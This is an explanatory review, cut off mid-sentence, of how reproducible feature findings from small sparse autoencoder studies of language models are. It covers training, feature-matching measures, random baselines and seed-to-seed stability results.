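# Reproducibility and statistical robustness of small-compute sparse autoencoder studies of language models

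## What does a small sparse autoencoder study do, and what does it claim?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one, using only a few of its own thousands of units at a time. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the models' own neurons are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. SAEs are meant to separate these concepts. Their learned units, called features (or latents in some papers), are often easier to interpret than neurons. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which calls for more consistent SAEs, lists examples from the small language model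 Pythia-160M, including a feature for the word "yellow" and another for "births" in Wikipedia's category tags.

Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but a study of a few features in a small model needs only a laptop, or at most a few days on a single graphics processor (GPU). Such studies often use one trained SAE and one batch of prompts, so it matters whether their findings would hold with a different SAE or different prompts.

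### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that each layer then updates. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Small studies usually take their activations from it because, as Joseph Bloom wrote in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), the residual stream at any layer holds "the total sum of previous output".

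Write $x$ for the activation vector of one token. An SAE processes it with an encoder and then a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ belongs to one feature and measures how far $x$ points in a particular direction. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts that measurement up or down, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The output $f(x)$ holds one number per feature, called the feature's activation. The decoder then multiplies each active feature's vector $d_i$, called its decoder direction, by the feature's activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder directions make up the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width, often 20 or 30 times the dimension of $x$.

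Each feature in an SAE has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Neel Nanda explained why the two differ in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, his early replication of SAE work by the AI company Anthropic. The decoder direction represents the concept. The encoder has to detect the concept despite interference from other concepts with overlapping directions, so the best direction for detecting it is not the best one for representing it. In Nanda's SAE, the median cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

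Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce a loss. The classic version is

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. Here $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct its input with thousands of features active at once, and nothing would push any single feature towards a single meaning. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

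A TopK SAE controls sparsity directly, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty. The researcher picks a number $k$, and the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses $k$ = 64, 128 or 256 and holds every decoder direction at length one, which makes activation sizes comparable between features and between runs. Two common alternatives are BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens so $k$ is only the average per token, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.

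Two numbers summarise the outcome. L0 is the average number of features active on a token; a TopK SAE fixes it at $k$, while the user of a ReLU SAE has to measure it. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation. Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, of which about 65 are active on an average token, and it explains 92.6% of the variance. When he put the reconstructions in place of the real activations, the model's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.45. These are respectable figures for the SAE as a whole. They carry no information about whether feature 4,000 means anything.

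### Training an SAE

One of the two common kinds of small study starts by training an SAE. Song and colleagues' recipe for Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI, is typical. They ran 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, through the frozen model and collected the residual stream activations at layer 8. The SAE had 16,384 features and about 25 million parameters, and it trained on batches of 2,048 activations for about 244,000 updates. Training code usually shuffles activations in a buffer first, because batches full of tokens from the same passage train the SAE badly.

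The features have no labels when training ends. To label one, Song and colleagues recorded its activations on 100,000 texts, took the ten passages with the strongest activations and asked GPT-4.1 to describe what they had in common. Shu and colleagues also describe a different approach, which is to interpret a feature from the words that its decoder direction would make the model more likely to output.

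The training seed is the number that fixes the SAE's initial weights and the other random choices in this procedure. Song and colleagues trained each Pythia configuration with three seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also keeps the order of the data constant, so that any difference between runs comes only from the initial weights. Many users will train with only one seed. The example configuration in *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's documentation for a widely used SAE library, sets the seed to 42, and anyone who copies the example gets one dictionary.

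The expensive part of the work is already done by the time an SAE study begins. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, put the training of Pythia-160M itself at 1,030 hours on A100 GPUs. SAEs cost far less:

- In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained on 5 to 50 million activations in under an hour on one A40 GPU.
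- *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives 30 minutes to two hours for about 74 million tokens on a workstation card with 24 GB of memory.
- *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives about three hours for 300 million tokens and 12 hours for 1.5 billion on one H100, a faster data-centre GPU. At those rates 500 million tokens would take four or five hours.
- At the high end, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports around 24 hours per SAE on an A100.

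Training several SAEs together can cost even less per SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs on the model Gemma-2-2B, each with about 500 million tokens, in 17 hours on two A800 GPUs, or little more than one GPU-hour per SAE. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* puts the total cost of six smaller runs on the same model at $1.20. This is probably because running the language model takes most of the compute when the SAE is small, as Nanda observed, and several SAEs can share one pass through the text. Almost anyone who could pay for one training seed could therefore afford a second or third.

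Recent work further reduces the computing resources needed to train an SAE. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found that an SAE can train repeatedly on a modest stored set of activations without losing reconstruction quality or interpretability, provided that the set is varied enough. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire, of the interpretability company Goodfire, stored the weights and the optimizer's running averages in fewer bits. For an SAE with 262,144 features, this cut memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and the time per step by 29%. Standard benchmark results barely changed, but in a smaller SAE, reconstruction error on rare, unusually large activations rose 23-fold. A different rounding method reduced that increase to about twofold. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* reports a time of 26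 minutes, which excludes the time needed to generate the activations.

### Analysing an SAE that someone else released

The other common kind of study uses published SAEs instead of training new ones. Bloom published 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, each trained on 300 million tokens, and the website Neuronpedia displays their features with automatically generated labels. An analyst writes or generates prompts, runs them through the model, and encodes the activations at one layer with an SAE. The analyst then reduces each prompt to one number per feature, for instance by averaging over the last few tokens. This produces a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, which the analyst can use to compare two groups of prompts, such as those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The analyst then examines the features that differ most between the groups.

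That inspection may include an intervention, in which the analyst edits the activations and measures how the output changes. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations, while steering adds a multiple of $d_i$.

All this can run on ordinary hardware. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, needed about ten minutes on a laptop to run 300 prompts through GPT-2 small and record the features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a larger laptop study on three models. Generating 4,000 text samples took up to 100 minutes for each of the two faster models, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took nine hours to generate 2,000. Encoding and ranking the features took 15 minutes per layer, and a steering experiment with about 600 samples took half an hour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature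 Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports using a data-centre GPU to process 8,828 prompts, which took at most about two hours for each analysis of each model.

An analyst who works this way can easily change the prompt seed, the number that determines which prompts a program generates or samples. The analyst can't change the training seed, because whoever released the SAE already chose it, and so has only one dictionary to study.

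### What a study can claim about a feature

Both kinds of study end in claims about particular features, not about the average quality of an SAE. These feature-level claims vary considerably in strength. The table illustrates this with one of Bloom's layer-5 features, which appears to be active on short stretches of text involving thanks or apologies. The behaviours in the table are hypothetical.

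| Claim | What it would mean here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | The dictionary has a unit that is active on this text | Activations on a sample of text |
| Its label is right | It is active on thanks and apologies and on little else | A test on fresh text, including text where it is weakly active or inactive |
| It is associated with a behaviour | It is more active when the model goes on to apologise | A comparison of prompts with and without the behaviour |
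| It causes the behaviour | Without it, the model apologises less | Ablation or steering, with controls |
| It would be found again | A newly trained SAE has the same feature | More training runs and a rule for matching features |

Taken literally, the claim that a feature exists is almost uninformative, because an SAE with 16,384 units has 16,384 features whatever the language model is doing. People usually mean that the model itself uses the concept, which does not follow from the presence of a unit in one dictionary.

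Feature labels are weaker evidence than they appear to be on a web page. A label based on the ten strongest activations may miss what the feature does on the thousands of tokens where it is only mildly active, and Bloom warned that such examples can mislead. Even an accurate label may describe only when a feature is active, which the subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* calls "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". For example, a feature can be reliably active on apologetic text without helping to produce it. An association between a feature and a behaviour doesn't establish causation either, because the feature may respond to a word that happens to be common in the prompts where the behaviour occurs.

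Whether a feature reappears in another SAE is a separate question from whether it affects the model's behaviour. A feature with a large, well-measured effect on the output could be missing from the next SAE, because the training seed changes which features appear, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A feature could also return in every run and have no effect. The first case is harmless for some purposes. An engineer who wants to steer one model with one SAE, for example, may not care whether another SAE has the same feature. A scientist who says that the model contains an apology feature should care, and Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, recommend explicit reproducibility checks wherever individual features are treated as scientific objects.

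### Reproducible, replicable, robust

A finding is *reproducible* if the same data and code give the same result. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* comes with a script that recomputes every number in the paper from the saved outputs and stops with an error if any differs. A finding is *replicable* if new data or a new training run gives the same result. One form of replicability is what Song and colleagues call consistency, which means that independent training runs converge on equivalent sets of features. Another is agreement between two samples of prompts. A finding is *robust* if it holds under other defensible choices, such as a neighbouring layer, a different width or another way of averaging over tokens.

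Researchers may see fixing the random seed and publishing the code as good practice. Doing so makes a result easy to reproduce, but rerunning the code with the same seed, however many times, doesn't show what a different seed would have produced.

Replication also requires estimating how much a number could vary by chance. The *standard error* estimates how much a figure typically varies from one sample to the next, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If a model answers 80% of 300 prompts correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 300}$, or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It is often about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of about 75% to 85%.

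With few observations, a confidence interval can be too wide to support the finding. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested features from GPT-2 small against 83 concepts. Seven features matched their concept well enough to count, and one of the seven (14%) was causally inert. The exact 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from below 1% to about 58%.

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. With enough prompts, even a trivial difference produces a small p-value, so studies also need an *effect size*, which measures how large the difference is. These studies commonly use Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as large.

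All four depend on what the researcher sampled. A study with 4,000 prompts and one SAE has a sample size of 4,000 for judging whether the result would hold on new prompts, but a sample size of one for judging whether it would hold with a new SAE.

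## How are the features of two runs compared?

Feature 4,000 in one SAE has no particular connection to feature 4,000 in another, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE whose encoder rows and decoder columns are shuffled in the same way. It has the same features and produces the same reconstructions, but its weights look completely different. To compare two SAEs, researchers must therefore first decide which features correspond. They can do this in several ways, which can give very different answers for the same two SAEs.

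### The measures

Let A and B be two SAEs with $F$ features each, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the decoder direction of feature $i$ in A and that of feature $j$ in B. Computing these similarities requires only the weights of the two SAEs, not running the language model.

The simplest measure is the *mean maximum cosine similarity* (MMCS). It finds the most similar feature in B for each feature in A and averages the results:

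$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i} \max_j c_{ij}$$

Several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B, so a single feature in B may count many times. The score can also change when A and B swap places, and some studies average the two directions.

*One-to-one matching* gives every feature in A its own partner in B. Among all possible pairings $\pi$, it picks the one with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all, although its running time grows with the cube of $F$. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two SAEs with 65,536 features. Their measure, the *pairwise mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC), is the average similarity under the best pairing:

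$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i} \lvert c_{i\,\pi(i)} \rvert$$

With more than two runs, they average this over all pairs of runs. Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions count as identical. That is standard in the mathematics of dictionary learning but questionable for SAEs whose activations are never negative, since one feature would add what the other subtracts.

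The average similarity is the same for an SAE whose features all have a similarity of 0.7 and one where 70% match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0. Paulo and Belrose therefore count matches. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and call a feature *shared* if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The threshold is necessary because one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a partner that is only moderately similar.

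The *reappearance rate* describes a single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, choose one SAE as an anchor and count how many of $N$ others contain a feature with a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j c^{(k)}_{ij} \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $c^{(k)}_{ij}$ compares the anchor with SAE $k$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, giving 95 comparisons per feature. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the comparisons and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

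Small studies have to use a much coarser measure of stability. In its main experiments, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares the anchor SAE with two others. It labels a feature stable if it has a match in both and unstable if it has a match in neither, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A feature that reappears in half of all runs would have a 25% chance of being labelled stable and the same chance of being labelled unstable.

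### A toy example

Suppose that SAE A has one feature for Monday, one for the other weekdays and one for the word "yellow". SAE B has a single feature for all weekdays, one for legal citations and one for "yellow". The decoder similarities are:

| | B: weekdays | B: citations | B: yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Monday | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A: other weekdays | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A: yellow | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

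The MMCS from A to B is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.87. From B to A it is 0.67, because nothing in A resembles the legal citations feature. PW-MCC is also 0.67, because it pairs the Monday feature with the weekdays feature, which leaves the "other weekdays" feature paired with the legal citations feature, at a similarity of 0.2.

All three of A's features have a decoder match of at least 0.7 in B, so all three meet the rule for reappearance. Now suppose the encoder matching picks the same partners, with similarities of 0.8 for Monday, 0.1 for the other weekdays and 0.5 for yellow. Only the Monday feature then qualifies as shared. One analyst could truthfully report that 100% of A's features reappear in B, and another that a third are shared.

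In real SAEs, the choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching seems to matter less than this example suggests. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced one with the other, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the fraction of shared features barely changed. Studies also differ in whether they count features that failed to train. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out any feature whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. An otherwise identical study that kept them would usually find less overlap. The same paper reports three measures (MMCS, the fraction of features with a decoder match above 0.7, and the fraction of shared features), which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies.

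### What two random dictionaries would score

Two dictionaries of random directions don't get an MMCS of zero. The cosine similarity between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. But MMCS takes the largest of $F$ such numbers. They follow a roughly normal distribution, so the chance that one of them exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls approximately as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The largest of $F$ numbers should be near the level that only one in $F$ exceeds. Setting $e^{-t^2/2} = 1/F$ gives $t = \sqrt{2 \ln F}$, and the *random-dictionary baseline* is therefore

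$$\text{baseline} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

For $F$ = 16,384 and $d$ = 768, $t$ is 4.41 standard deviations and the baseline is 0.16. This is slightly too high because the tail of a normal distribution is thinner than $e^{-t^2/2}$. The standard correction from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, subtracts

$$\frac{\ln \ln F + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2 \ln F}}$$

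from $t$. That leaves 3.86 standard deviations, or a baseline of about 0.14. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived a baseline of this kind that came within 0.03% of measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

The random baseline depends heavily on the model. Liu reports an MMCS of 0.73 for a small 128-dimensional model, 2.44 times the random baseline, so the baseline is 0.30. For GPT-2 small, a score of 0.30 would be about twice the baseline. For an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the same score would be more than four times the baseline. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $F$ and $d$.

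*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes reporting every stability score next to a random baseline for that measure. In its experiments with limited compute, reconstruction error appeared to have converged even though decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. It also proposes checking whether matched features are active on the same held-out text, and testing against synthetic data or downstream effects.

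Each measure needs its own baseline because the formula above applies only to MMCS. PW-MCC uses absolute values, which has the same effect as doubling the number of random directions and raises the expected maximum to about 0.15. One-to-one matching can then only lower the average. Counts of matches above 0.7 hardly need such a baseline, because 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 small and random directions would essentially never reach it. The easiest way to get the right baseline is to run the same code on two random dictionaries of the same size, as *PhysSAE* (2026) does for SAEs trained on neural networks that solve physics equations.

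Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, though. Trained features don't spread evenly over all the dimensions, so unrelated features can be more similar than random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that their unstable features effectively occupy about 60% of the dimensions. If a dictionary were spread evenly over 60% of 768 dimensions, the baseline would rise from 0.14 to about 0.18. Training SAEs on a language model with random weights is a more demanding control. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the fraction of stable features collapsed, which suggests that the matches in the trained model reflect something the model has learned.

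The random baseline is also the wrong comparison for SAEs that started from the same initial weights. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that the trained decoder directions of an SAE on Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.895 with their random initial directions. Two SAEs with the same starting point could therefore look very similar even if they had learned little in common. Paulo and Belrose say that Google DeepMind used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and they think an earlier study's success in matching features between layers likely depended on the shared seed.

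### Nine SAEs do not give 36 independent observations

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same data and compared every pair, which makes 36 comparisons. Each SAE takes part in eight of them, so one unusual run would shift eight numbers at once. The comparisons are therefore not independent, and their standard error can't be calculated as if they were.

The size of the error depends on $\rho$, the correlation between two pairs that have a run in common. With $S$ runs, there are $P = S(S-1)/2$ pairs, and each of them overlaps with $2(S-2)$ others. If similarities vary between pairs with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

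$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P}\,\bigl(1 + 2(S-2)\rho\bigr)$$

With nine runs, each pair shares a run with 14 others. If the differences between pairs come entirely from some runs being generally easier to match than others, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the bracket equals 8. The true standard error is then 2.8 times the naive one, and the 36 pairs are equivalent to only 4.5 independent pairs, the number you would get by using each run once. If $\rho$ is zero, the naive calculation is correct. Real cases should fall in between.

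A simple solution is to resample runs instead of pairs. Each resample draws nine runs at random from the nine, allowing repeats, and averages the similarity over all pairs except those that compare a run with itself, since their similarity is always 1. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the averages gives an approximate confidence interval. This doesn't work with three runs, because most draws contain only one or two different runs, so it's better to report all three pairwise values. Song and colleagues say that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC. That is plausible for an average over thousands of features, but two or three runs are too few to show much about how often a particular feature comes back.

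The reappearance rate avoids this problem for a single feature. Once the anchor is fixed, each of the other SAEs is an independent trial, so the usual formula for a proportion applies. A feature that reappears in 75% of 95 SAEs has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points.

Some confidence intervals in this literature don't account for variation between training seeds. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, resamples features and keeps all the pairs involving a feature together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, allow for different pairs of SAEs being evaluated on the same documents. Both take dependence into account but treat the trained SAEs as fixed. Their intervals show how much a result might change with other features or documents, but results from a newly trained SAE could still fall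 well outside them.

### Similar directions, different text

Two features can have the same decoder direction and be active on completely different tokens. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that decoder similarity only tests whether features write in similar directions. To test whether they are active in the same places, an analyst has to run the same text through both SAEs and compare the activations. Suvorikova and colleagues use

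$$a_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j'^2]}}$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the activations of the two features and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. This is 0 if the features are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. They prove that neither measure constrains the other: decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, and the reverse, even if both SAEs reconstruct their input perfectly.

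Decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ when a feature splits. Suppose a feature in A corresponds to two features in B that have the same decoder direction as the original, but each is active on a different part of the text. Both have a decoder similarity of 1 with the original. The activation similarity of each is the square root of its share of the original's squared activation, which is 0.71 for each half of an even split and 0.5 for a feature with a quarter share.

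Decoder similarity can also understate how much two runs agree. In *Feature Lottery?*, the final direction of a feature has an average cosine similarity of 0.895 with its random starting point. For a feature at that average, only about 20% of the squared length is new. If two SAEs with different seeds learned exactly the same new component, their decoder directions would still have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. *Feature Lottery?* therefore matches features by their activations.

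Activation measures have their own chance levels. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of tokens where both features are active divided by the number where at least one is. Two unrelated features would have an overlap of 0.33 if each were active on half of all tokens, but only 0.005 if each were active on 1%. Rare features can therefore look new because they are rare, and the paper compares its results with a baseline that accounts for this.

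All of these measures compare features in pairs, so they can miss structure that several features share. A feature can lack a match even when the second SAE has captured the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, although the individual directions differ. They reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time, and features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time.

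### Why 0.7?

No theory sets 0.7 as the threshold for treating two features as the same. Paulo and Belrose chose it after seeing that matched features fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so if two directions barely pass, projecting one onto the other keeps slightly less than half of its squared length. A threshold between two well-separated groups is reasonable, but the number of features that pass still depends on the exact value chosen.

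Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several types of SAE. Stricter thresholds reduced the fraction of stable features for every type but did not change the ranking of the types. Comparisons between methods are therefore safer than a statement such as "60% of features are stable", which needs to be reported with its threshold.

Some evidence suggests that features with high similarity have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model write explanations for matched features and rate how alike the explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosine similarities between 0.58 and 1 averaged 8.28, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group includes similarities well below and above 0.7, so the result can't show whether 0.7 is a better threshold than 0.6 or 0.8.

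Li used a harder test, although on vision models. He removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed the matching feature learned by another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In one setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. Across all three main settings, every pair that passed had both similarities at or above 0.7.

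Li's formula for the difference between two features' contributions at the layer where the SAEs operate helps explain why so many failed:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,a$$

Here $c$ is the decoder similarity, $a$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is how strongly the second feature is active relative to the first. With the most favourable $r$, the error is $1 - c^2a^2$, so it is 25% or less only if $c \times a$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 would exceed that limit even if both features were active on exactly the same tokens. Li chose the 25% limit, and more pairs would pass a looser one. Still, a match at 0.7 is weak evidence that two features are interchangeable in an experiment.

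## How many features return when only the random seed changes?

Published estimates range from less than a third of an SAE's features to about three quarters. Three groups measured this by training SAEs repeatedly on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Their results differ partly because they measured similarity differently and partly because the SAEs themselves differed.

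### Three measurements

Paulo and Belrose first compared two TopK SAEs trained on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward network inside each layer) in Pythia-160M. Under their strict rule, which requires both the encoder and the decoder to match, 42% of features had a counterpart in the other SAE. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Song and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. TopK had the highest average decoder similarity (PW-MCC) between runs, at 0.82. It also scored highest on Gemma-2-2B, where two SAEs with 65,536 features had a similarity of 0.79. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 small. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

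| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Number of SAEs | 9 | 3 | 96 |
| Measure | Share of features that match by encoder and decoder | Mean decoder similarity after one-to-one matching | Mean share of other SAEs with a decoder match |
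| Result | 42% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

These averages combine features that differ widely in how often they return. About 35% of features appeared in only one of Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have had no counterpart in the other eight. So roughly a third of the dictionary had very little chance of returning, while the rest returned fairly often. The share of unique features fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that doesn't, so more seeds would probably not have produced counterparts for all of them.

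Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split, but with a smaller group of features that rarely return. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of comparisons, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they returned in at most 5%. Relatively few had a return rate near the average of 75%.

They then tested how much the unstable features matter by removing random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction. They measured the explained variance of the reduced reconstruction, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token with it inserted. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing unstable features still did much less damage on both measures, which shows that unstable features matter little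 on average. A single unstable feature could still be important for a particular behaviour, because the test removed features in random groups and measured the effect on ordinary text.

### Why the figures differ

The 42% and the 0.82 both come from Pythia-160M, but the 42% is a share of features and the 0.82 is an average similarity. As a rough conversion, 83% of the 16,383 matched pairs from two of Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a similarity of at least 0.58, so at most 83% were above 0.7.

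Gerasimov and colleagues' 0.75 is easier to compare with the 42%, because the average reappearance rate across features is also the share of one SAE's features that another SAE is expected to match. However, they required only the decoders to match, which is easier to achieve than a match on both encoder and decoder.

The measures don't explain the whole gap. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average was below 0.72, compared with 0.82 for Song and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were twice as wide, and they found that wider SAEs overlap less. They also used the MLP's output instead of the residual stream. Training length can't explain the lower average, because they trained on 16 times as many tokens and longer training raises the overlap.

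Two other studies of Pythia-160M's residual stream came close to Song and colleagues' result. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average best-match similarity of 0.80 at layer 6, where 67% of features had a match in both of the other runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports 0.81 at layer 12 for TopK SAEs with only 4,096 features. An average of about 0.8 seems typical for TopK SAEs of moderate width on this model's residual stream.

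These figures may not hold at another layer or width. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the SAE width from 16,384 to 65,536 on Pythia-160M, the share of stable features rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 but fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7. In the widest SAE at layer 7, 47% of features were unstable. On GPT-2, with SAEs of the same width, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

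The effect of $k$ is more regular. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap at higher $k$, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of stable features on the smaller model Pythia-70M was 64% at $k$ = 64, 56% at $k$ = 128 and only 3% at $k$ = 256. At $k$ = 256, 69% of features were dead (never active), but even among the live features only about 16% were stable.

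### What the runs still had in common

Paulo and Belrose trained every SAE on the same tokens in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but someone who repeats a study from scratch may also shuffle the data differently. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests, without testing it, that a shared order makes features easier to match. The published figures may therefore be somewhat higher than those from a fully independent replication.

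This problem is more serious in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, because all of its SAEs share one seed, as the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose. Two SAEs of the same shape, trained on neighbouring layers, therefore probably started from identical weights. Agreement among Gemma Scope SAEs is thus not independent evidence that a feature belongs to the language model. An independent check would require training a new SAE with a different seed.

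### Is TopK or ReLU more stable?

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, by a wide margin: 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 agree with Paulo and Belrose:

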